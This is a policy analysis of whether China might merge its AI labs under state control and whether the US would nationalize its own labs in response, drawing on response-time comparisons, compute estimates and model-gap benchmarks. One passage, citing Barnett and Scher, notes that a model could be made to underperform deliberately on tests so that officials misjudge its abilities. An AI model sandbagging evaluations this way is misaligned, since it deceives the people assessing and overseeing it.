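- On April 10, 2021, it fined Alibaba nearly $2.8 billion. Alibaba thanked the regulators.
- On July 2, 2021, the CAC announced an investigation of Didi, a ride-hailing company that had listed in New York two days earlier despite the CAC's advice to wait.

China's case against Alibaba began in December 2020 and took less than four months. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook that same month. A judge dismissed the suit in June 2021, and the commission refiled it and lost in November 2025. The American suit sought a more drastic outcome, breaking up the company, but that doesn't fully explain the gap between four months and almost five years. On this evidence, China has a large advantage in the decision lag when the US government has to win in court.

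The Chinese case looks slower if measured from 2015, when JD.com complained that its competitor Alibaba was forcing merchants to sell only on Alibaba's platform. That was the offence in the case, but the authorities did not open the case until five years after the complaint. They then completed it in four months.

China's leaders might also be slower to act on AI than they were on Ant. Press accounts of the Ant case stress the leaders' anger at Ma's speech, and some suggest rivalry among political factions. Zhang thinks the deeper cause was the regulators' long conflict with Ant, and that after the speech they stopped holding back what they knew. Both explanations could be true, but either way the immediate trigger was a public challenge to the party's authority, which any politician would understand at once. A chart of a model's performance on research tasks is a much less obvious reason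 to act.

The crackdown ended because it hurt the economy. On April 29, 2022, with cities under lockdown, the Politburo promised to support the "platform economy" (Yao and Zhu (2022), *China signals easing of tech squeeze in bid to lift economy*, Reuters). CSIS's *April 2022 Politburo Meeting* lists the war in Ukraine and COVID among the pressures behind the change. The pledges gave few details but set off a sharp rally in Chinese stocks, according to Caixin's *China’s Politburo Ignites Market Rally With Vows on Growth* (2022). Regulators closed the case against Ant on July 7, 2023, with a fine of 7.12 billion yuan (Chen and Liu (2023), *Ant Group gets ‘very manageable’ $984 million fine*).

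Beijing stopped Ant's listing ten days after the speech, but reorganizing the company took much longer. In December 2020 regulators told Ant to separate payments from lending and to restructure as a financial holding company. Ant was slow to comply, so they summoned it again in April 2021 with stricter demands, and the fine that ended the affair came more than two years later. Ant had strong reasons to cooperate and no realistic way to sue, so the delay came from the work of reorganizing, which Beijing's authority did little to shorten.

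### Ministries, provinces and researchers

To bring its AI labs together, China would have to decide which ministry would control them. The Science Ministry led AI policy until 2020, the CAC led it next, and then the CAC and the NDRC shared the lead. Singer and Sheehan couldn't name a lead agency for the current era. Agencies compete hard for the lead because their place in the order of signatures on a major rule affects their budgets and their officials' careers. The Commerce Ministry has since taken charge of AI exports, and the military would surely want a say in a national project. Xi could settle the matter quickly by choosing one of these agencies or creating a new body, as he has done in finance. But the losing agencies would still hold many of the licences, data and staff that the winner needed.

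Local governments have built their AI industries in competition with one another. The northeastern province of Liaoning has set a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. Other local governments offer prizes and subsidies to projects that move to their area. Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, screens the lab's potential investors and has told headhunters to leave its staff alone, according to reports that Singer and Sheehan cite. Officials who guard a company that closely would probably be reluctant to hand it to a national project based in another city.

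The same rivalry has scattered China's compute. In the DigiChina forum, the analyst Kendra Schaefer describes local governments racing to build data centers to meet official targets, often with little regard for power supply or demand. A state-backed think tank puts China's cloud utilization at about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. To fix this, the new five-year plan calls for a national network that sends work to idle machines. Beijing could order a province to give up its chips, but connecting scattered data centers with different hardware well enough to train one large model is a hard engineering problem.

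Researchers are the hardest part of a lab for officials to move by decree. Some DeepSeek employees had reportedly given up their passports by 2025, which makes it difficult for them to leave for California. They could more easily join another Chinese company, and a growing number of companies are building models. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes companies from other parts of the technology industry building large language models from scratch, including the Chinese equivalents of Apple and DoorDash. Lin (2026) calls the domestic competition brutal in *Forged in a Knife Fight*. The government could also stop researchers from moving between Chinese companies, but only by freezing hiring across the industry.

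Policy in 2026 has mostly moved away from consolidation. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University points out in the same forum that the five-year plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach and their partners on state-funded projects. Private money is also spreading across companies. In one week in October, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported that Tencent was backing DeepSeek's new funding round while running its own AI research, and that Manus had raised $500 million to continue alone. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls the Chinese approach "managed pluralism", which suits an industry where many companies compete and the state watches them closely.

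### Steering without a takeover

Many China specialists would argue that Beijing does not need to seize its AI labs because it can already steer them. The Cairo Review makes this case. Even in a crisis, it expects Beijing to begin with tighter licensing, compulsory government access, control over who gets compute, and direct instructions to managers. A formal takeover would also be hard to reconcile with a 2025 law in which the party reaffirmed its support for private business.

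Chinese companies often do what the government wants before it orders them to. Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, describes the financial incentives for doing so. The Finance Ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and subsidies have reportedly cut power bills by up to half for some data centers that use Chinese chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's and Cambricon's chips before the five-year plan was final because public-sector customers had come to expect it.

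For years, the Chinese government has had much more control than the American government over everyday matters in its AI industry, such as which markets companies serve and which chips they support. In that sense, China has already taken control faster, though a comparison based only on ownership would miss this.

But steering takes months, and it works only when companies know what the government wants and can profit from doing it. Subsidies would not have prepared a lab for a sudden government request to stop a training run, share its best method with a competitor or give up half its chips. Encouragement had already not been enough to get DeepSeek's training runs working on Huawei's chips.

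The Cairo Review also lists what might push Beijing beyond steering:

- A lab becomes indispensable and resists guidance on military or security matters.
- A model causes a serious accident or political disturbance.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, most likely over Taiwan.
- American labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies with other priorities.
- Labs escape state control over compute, for example by using data centers abroad.

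It considers the American threshold perhaps the most important of these. That is plausible, but China's response to ChatGPT is a precedent against it. China's response to another American advance may depend on whether its leaders see it as a military threat or, as with ChatGPT, a commercial setback.

### Response times compared

| Country | Event | Government action | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
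| China | Jack Ma's speech, October 24, 2020 | Halt to Ant's listing | 10 days |
| China | Didi's listing in New York, June 30, 2021 | Public investigation | 2 days |
| China | Meta's purchase of Manus, December 29, 2025 | Order to reverse it | About 4 months |
| China | Announcement of Mythos, April 7, 2026 | Registration duty for AI exports | About 6 months |
| United States | Announcement of Mythos, April 7, 2026 | Voluntary early access for officials | 8 weeks |
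| United States | Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, February 24, 2026 | Federal ban on Claude | 3 days |
| United States | Launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 9, 2026 | Export controls | 3 days |

There are few cases, and they include only occasions when a government acted. The starting points also make both governments look faster than they were. China's central bank had been worrying about Ant for two years before the speech, and American testers had been examining Fable's safeguards for weeks before its launch.

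The responses to Mythos are the closest thing to a direct comparison, because both governments were reacting to the same model. Washington acted first, although its measure was voluntary and Beijing's was compulsory. The comparison also favors the United States, because Anthropic had briefed American officials on Mythos, while for Beijing it was a foreign model. Beijing's export rules had other causes too. Still, the case shows that stronger legal powers don't guarantee an earlier response.

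The two countries can block something about equally quickly, but China has a clearer advantage in making its decisions last. The American export controls ended after 18 days, and a judge ruled the broad ban on Claude unlawful within six months. The CAC ordered Didi's app out of Chinese app stores days after opening its investigation, and the app stayed out for about a year and a half. A Chinese lab that received a stop order would have little hope of waiting it out or overturning it, which would matter a great deal if a dangerous period lasted longer than a few weeks.

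Neither government has merged frontier labs, so there are no response times to compare. The nearest Chinese precedent is the merger of the country's two big state-owned train makers, which was announced at the end of December 2014 and completed about five months later. The two companies had the same owner and similar products, and their engineers were not at risk of leaving for start-ups. China's AI labs have different owners, and their staff have other job offers. Beijing could probably announce a merger of the labs within days of deciding on it, but getting them to work as one lab would probably take longer than five months.

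## Would merging its AI efforts help China catch up?

A merged Chinese project could have two or three times as much compute as the country's largest lab has now. Based on figures for the end of 2025, it would still have had about half as much as OpenAI, much of it on slower chips in scattered places. The merger would also put at risk the competition and overseas income that have helped Chinese labs stay close to the frontier.

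### How far behind are Chinese models?

The smallest recent estimate of the gap is about two months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before the release of a model's weights a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score. It uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows every day until a better open-weight model is released and shrinks it.

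Kimi did better on another index from the same firm. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that, at its October launch, the model ranked behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

The US government's estimate is much larger. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put that model about eight months behind the American frontier when officials tested it in April. Their method, which resembles the scoring of school exams, uses the record of which models solved which questions to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months.

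The choice of tests explains much of that difference. On three mathematics contests, DeepSeek V4 came within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test of translating code between programming languages, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. The testers work for a government with an interest in the answer, but they chose their tests before they saw the results. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a smaller gap on public tests (four to six months) than on private ones (eight to ten). Labs can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private results are probably the better guide to how the model will do on unfamiliar work.

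The research organization Epoch AI compared the best Chinese and American models from 2023 to December 2025. A separate Epoch AI comparison covers open-weight and closed models from any country since January 2026.

| Estimate | What it compares | When | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the US frontier | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
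| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and proprietary models | November 4, 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and proprietary models | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |

The gap also varies by skill. In July 2026, American and British officials tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous flagship. One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Moonshot has since released a much stronger model, so that result may be out of date.

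A fair estimate for late 2026 is that released Chinese models trail released American ones by three to eight months. The gap between unreleased models could be larger or smaller, since, as Raschka points out, labs may have reached a given score privately before they released anything. A government planning a takeover would care most about the unreleased models.

### China's share of the world's compute

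China is much further behind in compute than in model quality. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. It puts Google's share at about 25%, and the combined share of Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

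Analysts count compute in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. The world had roughly 20 million of them at the end of 2025, so China's 5% comes to about 1.1 million. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and computers that Chinese companies rent abroad:

- Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by then, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the central figure raises China's total to about 1.8 million, or 9% of the world's compute.
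- ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the supply at about 2.8 million, including compute rented abroad, or 14%. Its range runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million.

Spending plans suggest that China won't close this gap soon. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chan attributes China's progress despite lower spending to more efficient models, smuggled chips, overseas compute and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

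### What pooling half the chips would do

This example assumes that the largest Chinese lab has a fifth of the country's compute and that the state gives it half. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.19 million.

| What counts as China's compute | National total | Largest lab (20%) | Pooled project (50%) | Project as share of OpenAI | Project as share of Anthropic |
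|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legally bought and domestic chips | 1.1 million | 0.22 million | 0.55 million | 32% | 46% |
| The same plus smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 0.36 million | 0.9 million | 52% | 76% |
| Total including rented compute abroad | 2.8 million | 0.56 million | 1.4 million | 80% | 118% |

The lab's compute grows by a factor of 2.5 in every row because the increase depends only on its starting share. A lab that started with 10% would get five times as much compute, and one that started with 40% would get 25% more.

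In the middle row, the largest Chinese lab starts with roughly as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2024. OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled during 2025, so pooling would move the Chinese lab from about a year behind in compute to five or six months behind. That is a real gain, but China can make it only once. To stay five or six months behind, the project would then have to increase its compute as fast as OpenAI does.

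The comparison with OpenAI's total may understate how much research the project could do. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the rest to serve customers. A state project with no customers could put all 0.9 million H100-equivalents into research, slightly more than OpenAI used for research and training. This is the best case for a merger on paper, and it would require Beijing to shut down many of the AI services that now run on those chips or sharply cut their compute.

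The US government could also pool American labs' compute. The five leading labs together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and half of that would have exceeded ChinaTalk's central estimate for all of China.

### Why the chips don't simply add up

H100-equivalents compare chips by their rated speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates them by dividing the maximum number of low-precision calculations a chip can do per second by the H100's maximum, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million Google TPUv7 chips, each rated at about 2.3 H100s, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The calculation leaves out memory, the speed of the connections between chips, breakdowns and software.

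Those omissions matter most in a large training run. Each chip works on part of a batch of data, and the chips combine their results before any of them starts the next batch, so the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones. If a cluster has 500,000 fast chips and 500,000 that run at half the speed, and every chip gets the same amount of work, the fast ones spend half their time waiting and the whole cluster does no more than the fast chips could do alone. Engineers can recover much of the loss by giving the slow chips less work, but they then have to write and tune software for two kinds of hardware and make sure both produce results close enough to combine.

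Training one model across distant cities also requires sending large amounts of data between them. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of updates at two bytes per parameter is 2 terabytes. A connection carrying 100 gigabits per second needs 160 seconds to send that from one city to another, and a training run may need many thousands of such exchanges. Faster connections help, as does exchanging updates less often, though that can make the finished model worse.

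A merger could pool China's AI chips, which vary a lot, but it would not fix their flaws. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that people at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Epoch AI wrote in 2025, in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, that domestic chips were divided among many developers and often defective.

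Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese labs still train their frontier models mostly on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad. Beijing can't requisition a data center in another country, and the US government could more easily justify cutting off a Chinese state project than cutting off a private company. The largest total in the pooling example therefore includes the compute that China would be most likely to lose in a merger.

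Scattered chips are still useful for work that doesn't need constant communication, such as running small experiments, generating training data and answering users' questions, which is a large part of what labs do. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A pooled project could run many more experiments even if it never connected its sites for one giant training run.

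### The national computing network

China could get some of this benefit without merging any labs. Only about 20% of the country's installed AI chips are running at any given moment, according to a guess in a second ChinaTalk analysis. The figure is very uncertain, but if it is roughly right, using the idle chips would add more usable compute than moving busy ones between labs.

China has been building a national system for sharing computing power since 2022, when the NDRC, the state planner, launched the National Integrated Computing Network, better known as "Eastern Data, Western Computing". The network has eight national hubs and ten clusters of data centers, and sends work from the coastal cities to places such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheap. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes how a start-up in Shanghai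 can use it to train a model in Inner Mongolia, and finds no American equivalent.

Local subsidies work against merging by helping small labs survive and spreading the country's chips over more of them. Many local governments issue vouchers that typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost of renting compute for training, and they compete on how much they offer. Hangzhou has offered as much as $1.1 million in a single voucher.

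Press reports also describe a plan for a national data-center network costing about 2 trillion yuan, or roughly $300 billion, though the total is best treated as provisional. Even the full amount would be less than half of the $650 billion that, according to Chan's testimony, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone. Chip supply is a tighter limit than money. Chinese factories struggle to make enough advanced chips, and a bigger construction budget does little for data centers that don't have them.

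### Shared research and lost income

Merging China's labs would spread their findings less than one might expect, because they already publish so much. Chan notes that DeepSeek developed a way for models to process long texts with less computation, and Zhipu adopted it without a merger. Labs rarely publish failed experiments, details of their training data or ideas they are still working on. In a joint project, they would share those too.

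Merging could also stop labs from solving the same problem several times. The clearest case is adapting models to Chinese chips, which Graylin and colleagues count as one of the main problems caused by the chip shortage. Every lab that moves from Nvidia to Huawei needs engineers to rewrite and test its software, and one good team could do much of that work for everyone. Duplicate models are becoming less of a problem, since the Shanghai conference had more than 100 models on show in 2025 and far fewer a year later.

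Better security is harder to count as a benefit of merging for now, because a lab that gives away its weights has little to lose from their theft. If a merged project stopped publishing, it would have fewer sites to protect, but one successful spy could take the whole country's best work.

The commercial losses would start early. Chinese users and businesses pay little for text models and general assistants, so the labs' growth comes increasingly from customers abroad. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese start-ups with overseas plans often resist government investment because state ownership can put off foreign customers. Full state control would surely put them off more. The state could replace the lost revenue, but not the information labs get from paying customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may pull ahead by training their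 models directly on user feedback. A secret project would have much less of that feedback.

A merger might also narrow the range of research. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu want to reach AGI by scaling up language models, while other Chinese researchers think AI has to learn from robots and cars in the physical world. American Affairs argues that the central government hasn't chosen between these approaches and supports several at once. A single national project would have to choose one, or at least decide which gets most of the chips.

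If four labs pursue different ideas and each has a 30% chance of finding the next big improvement, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. A merged lab that put everything into one idea would need to raise that idea's chance from 30% to more than 76% to do better. This calculation overstates the benefit of competition, because real labs copy each other and their chances aren't independent. A merged lab could also fund several ideas at once, though its director would have to keep funding research that they expected to fail.

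### Chips and electric cars

China has used both methods before. The state's largest attempt to direct a technology from above has been in chips. In 2014 the government set a goal of leading the world in all the main parts of the chip industry by 2030, and American export controls later made the effort far more urgent. Chan calls the effort a "Manhattan Project-like program".

China has had mixed results in replacing foreign AI chips. Chinese companies supplied 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025, about half of them from Huawei, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% of the market before 2023. They gained share partly because Washington kept Nvidia out. Chinese factories still can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML, and making do with older ones raises costs and produces more defective chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the advanced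 machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

The central government subsidized electric car buyers for more than a decade and cities backed local carmakers, but dozens of companies, by contrast, had to compete for customers. Many failed, and the survivors got very good at making cheap cars. In 2025 BYD sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla. Robotics is at an earlier stage of the same process. More than 200 robot companies exhibited at the Shanghai conference, and people in the industry told Graylin and colleagues that they expected a wave of closures and takeovers within one to two years.

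The chip program is a good guide to the physical side of AI, because data centers, power lines and chip factories need long-term funding and coordination between many suppliers, and the state is good at providing both. It is a poor guide to model research. Chinese chipmakers know what they are trying to build, because foreign companies already make it, and they can spend ten years getting there. Today's best AI model would be obsolete by the time a lab had spent ten years reproducing it.

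Chinese AI has so far developed more like the country's electric car industry, with many companies, local support and very low prices. That record suggests competition will keep producing efficient models and spreading them through the economy. But competition also divides the country's best chips among labs, and training a frontier model may take a large share of them. Carmakers don't face the same problem, because they can build a competitive car without controlling a large share of the country's steel.

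The chip program also shows that companies can coordinate without merging. Huawei leads a network of factories and equipment makers that remain separate companies. A similar program for AI might have a shared computing cluster and one team writing software for Huawei's chips, while the labs still compete on research.

### How long a merger would take to pay off

A full merger, like the one in the scenario *AI 2027*, would first have to make up for the disruption it caused. Suppose Chinese labs trail by six months and advance at the American pace, so the gap stays the same. The merger stops progress for three months while people move and managers argue about the research plan, and the gap grows to nine months. The merged project then advances faster than the Americans:

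| Speed compared with American labs | Time to return to a six-month gap | Time to catch up completely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 25% faster | 1 year | 3 years |
| 50% faster | 6 months | 1.5 years |

These speeds are invented, and two and a half times the compute might give a bigger boost than any of them. A boost that large seems unlikely on current evidence, given the mixed hardware and the loss of foreign chips and customers. Even in the 50% case, China would be worse off for the first nine months than if it had done nothing, because it would stop for three months and then need six more to recover the lost progress.

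Sharing compute while leaving the labs separate would avoid most of the three-month stop, so it looks like the better choice for a government that mainly wants to catch up. It would still be politically difficult, because officials would have to decide which lab gets the largest block of chips and tell its competitors to manage with less.

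## Would the United States nationalize its AI companies in response to China?

If China merged its labs, the US government would probably tighten its hold on the American ones and leave them in private hands. A merger in China could cause a takeover in the United States only if five things happened in order:

1. China brings its labs together under the state.
2. Washington finds out.
3. American leaders see the merger as a threat.
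4. They conclude that private American labs can't meet it.
5. They choose nationalization over something cheaper.

If each step had a 70% chance once the previous one had happened, the whole chain would have a 17% chance. The first and last steps look less likely than 70%. But this chain is only one route to nationalization, and a president could nationalize a lab for reasons that have little to do with China.

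### The case for a strong reaction

The best-known prediction comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* includes a chapter, *IV. The Project*, that forecasts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected that a few more large jumps in AI ability would convince scientists and officials that AGI was close. A frightening demonstration would follow, perhaps an AI hacking critical systems by itself, and Washington might discover Chinese spies inside the labs. Congress would then spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, the labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

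He compares this to March 2020, when the United States went within weeks from playing down COVID-19 to shutting down and spending more than a tenth of its GDP. His other comparison, the atomic bomb, suggests a slower start. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, but the government at first gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research. American officials then ignored a British report on the bomb for months, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941.

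Aschenbrenner expects the labs' relationship with the government to be something like Boeing's with the Pentagon, perhaps through a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the state. He doesn't think the government has to own the labs. The companies could keep their shareholders but would lose much of their independence.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put an AGI program at the top of its *2024 Report to Congress* that November. All 12 members voted for the report. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, and recommended two specific steps:

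- Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies.
- The defense secretary would give AI goods a "DX rating", the higher of two priority levels under the Defense Production Act, so that suppliers filled the program's orders first.

Neither step transfers a company to the state. The commission's evidence about China also drew criticism. The Obsolete Newsletter, by a freelance journalist who covers AI and geopolitics, called the evidence for the recommendation "threadbare". In a Reuters story carried by ThePrint, commission member Jacob Helberg said that China was "racing towards AGI". Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI at all. Chinese policy documents since 2017 fall somewhere between these two claims.

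A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, according to The Cairo Review. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used nearly the same words when it asked the Energy Department to draw up options in case superintelligence looked likely. The Cairo Review treats Blackburn's phrase as an early sign of contingency planning, which seems right. The phrase matters mainly because presidents in a crisis tend to choose options that have already been drafted.

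Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that as of May 21, 2026, most of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts were on track and most of his political ones were not. The labs hadn't merged, Congress hadn't spent trillions, and Washington had loosened its export controls. Since then, American AI agents have broken into other companies' systems. Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations like these to be one of the main triggers for a government project, but the government responded with voluntary commitments. His prediction could still come true by 2028.

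### Would Washington notice, and would it be alarmed?

China mostly moved away from consolidating its AI companies in 2026, so the United States may never have a consolidation to respond to. If China did fully merge its labs, the merger would be hard to hide. Alibaba and Zhipu are listed companies and would have to tell shareholders about a change of control. Chinese labs also publish model weights every few months, and foreign developers would notice if they all stopped.

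In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Barnett and Scher suggest that governments watch for a similar halt in AI publications and monitor data centers, chip production and unusual loads on the power grid. They also warn that a developer could make a model deliberately underperform on tests, so foreign officials might know that a project existed and still misjudge the model's abilities.

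State control would be much harder to spot if officials began directing one lab's research through unpublished instructions, because the lab's ownership, buildings and product launches could all stay the same.

Many in Congress already see Chinese AI as an arm of the state. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called the free release of Chinese models a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make other countries dependent. An annex covers Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. Members who see Chinese AI this way could be alarmed without a merger, and they might react less to one than expected because it would confirm what they thought.

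The White House has been less consistent. The closest test so far was the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, which surprised both Washington and Beijing. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, and within four months his administration had dropped a planned control on the weights of advanced American models. Washington thus gave its labs more freedom after the biggest Chinese AI surprise to date. But R1 came from a private company and had no obvious military use, so a state-run project might well provoke a harsher response.

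### Could private labs meet the threat?

Washington would have little reason to think its AI labs aren't capable enough. Their released models lead China's by several months, and they have far more compute. They also raise money on a scale that Congress would struggle to match. Barnett and Scher put peak spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program at about half a percent of GDP each. Half a percent of American GDP today is roughly $150 billion, less than a quarter of what the four biggest-spending technology companies planned to spend in 2026. If the government took over the labs and scared off their investors, it would have to replace some of that money from the federal budget.

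Pooling compute could still speed up American AI development. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that putting American compute under one organization would alone bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year, though an extra year of scale needn't mean an extra year of progress in ability. But a merger would disrupt American labs as it would Chinese ones, and a three-month halt in work would use up half of a six-month lead.

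Staffing would be a particular problem because many researchers at American labs are foreign citizens, who generally can't get a full security clearance. A classified project would have to leave them out or make exceptions, and competitors abroad would be eager to hire anyone it turned away.

The case against private labs is much stronger on security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Nobody has published proof of that, but Congress takes the general danger seriously. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reports that witnesses at a House hearing in June 2026 said decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably can't protect its models against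 an all-out Chinese effort. Protecting them would require staff vetting, constant monitoring, secure workplaces and physical protection for data centers, and he considers this security problem almost enough on its own to justify a government project.

The risk of espionage is a good argument for state control of security, but a weaker one for state ownership. Private companies already build fighter jets and submarines under security clearances and government inspections. State projects also leak. Klaus Fuchs worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos and passed its design to the Soviet Union.

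### Cheaper measures

American governments have usually responded to foreign technological shocks by funding private companies. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States set up a Pentagon research agency within months and NASA within a year, and both relied heavily on contractors. Even the Manhattan Project hired DuPont to build and run its plutonium reactors.

A closer precedent comes from January 2018, when Axios published a proposal from inside the National Security Council for a government-built 5G phone network, mainly in response to China's strength in network equipment. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, whom Trump had appointed, opposed the idea the next day, and the government never adopted it. The comparison with AI is limited because 5G never looked like a technology that could decide a war.

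The commission that called for an AGI race has itself moved to other proposals. Its first recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* includes a chapter on China's bid to control AI "from wafer to weights". Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes the remedies:

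- Chinese open-weight models would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited permit for certain sensitive uses.
- Suppliers would have to disclose more about where a model came from.
- Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to show that the sales didn't use up manufacturing capacity that America needs.

The House committee's similar recommendations include building an American alternative to cheap Chinese models, tracking which models companies use and penalizing illicit copying. The committee sees a serious, state-backed Chinese threat, but its recommendations leave American labs under their current owners.

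Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute would oppose a takeover even if the threat were worse. He argues that competition shows an industry which ideas work, and that officials who co-own AI companies would start choosing the winners. As evidence, he points to US Steel, where the Trump administration used its golden share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He also fears that a government with a stake in AI models would try to influence their answers. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, has similarly warned of a "Central Government AI". He also called a plan for public stakes a "stupidity tax" (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

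The steel plant is a good example of what politicians do with a veto, and the worry about speech grows as more people get their information from chatbots. Thierer's alternatives are less convincing in an emergency. Broad taxes and generally applicable regulation could spread AI's profits and limit its harms, but they would do little for a president who believed that China was six months from decisive capability.

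The Cairo Review lists four developments that could make measures short of nationalization look inadequate: a Chinese breakthrough, proof that a rival had paired frontier models with its military, a dangerous model at home, and an American training run that officials learned about too late. In its forecast, the government would resort to outright seizure only after milder controls had failed or in a crisis. The most plausible case is probably a war over Taiwan in which the military depends on one lab's model and the company refuses an order. A president might then accept the legal risk of taking over that one company, though this would fall far short of nationalizing the industry.

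### Public ownership for other reasons

By 2026 the American argument for public ownership had less to do with China. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the question was who would own the technology and benefit from it. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, warned that the labs were inviting nationalization by threatening white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military.

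Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders make a more careful case for nationalization in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argue that a frontier model is very expensive to train and loses most of its value within months, while competitors offer nearly the same thing and Chinese labs give away models that are only slightly worse. If investors gave up on OpenAI and Anthropic, the government could turn their research arms into something like the national laboratories and run their data centers like water or power utilities. Congress would oversee the work, and the models would be open to the public.

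| Source | Date | Main reason | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Superintelligence, Chinese espionage | Government-led project, probably through contracts |
| US-China commission | November 2024 | Race with China | Funded program through contracts |
| *America's Superintelligence Project* | 2025 | Chinese espionage and sabotage | Government role in a secure project |
| Karp | March and June 2026 | Jobs, refusal of military work | Full nationalization (a prediction) |
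| Senator Sanders | June 2026 | Wealth and power | Half of each big company |
| Schneier and Sanders | August 2026 | Failure in the markets | Public agencies |

In these examples, the people most worried about China wanted contracts and security, while those who proposed government ownership were worried about money and power at home. These are only a few examples, but they don't fit the idea that fear of China leads to nationalization.

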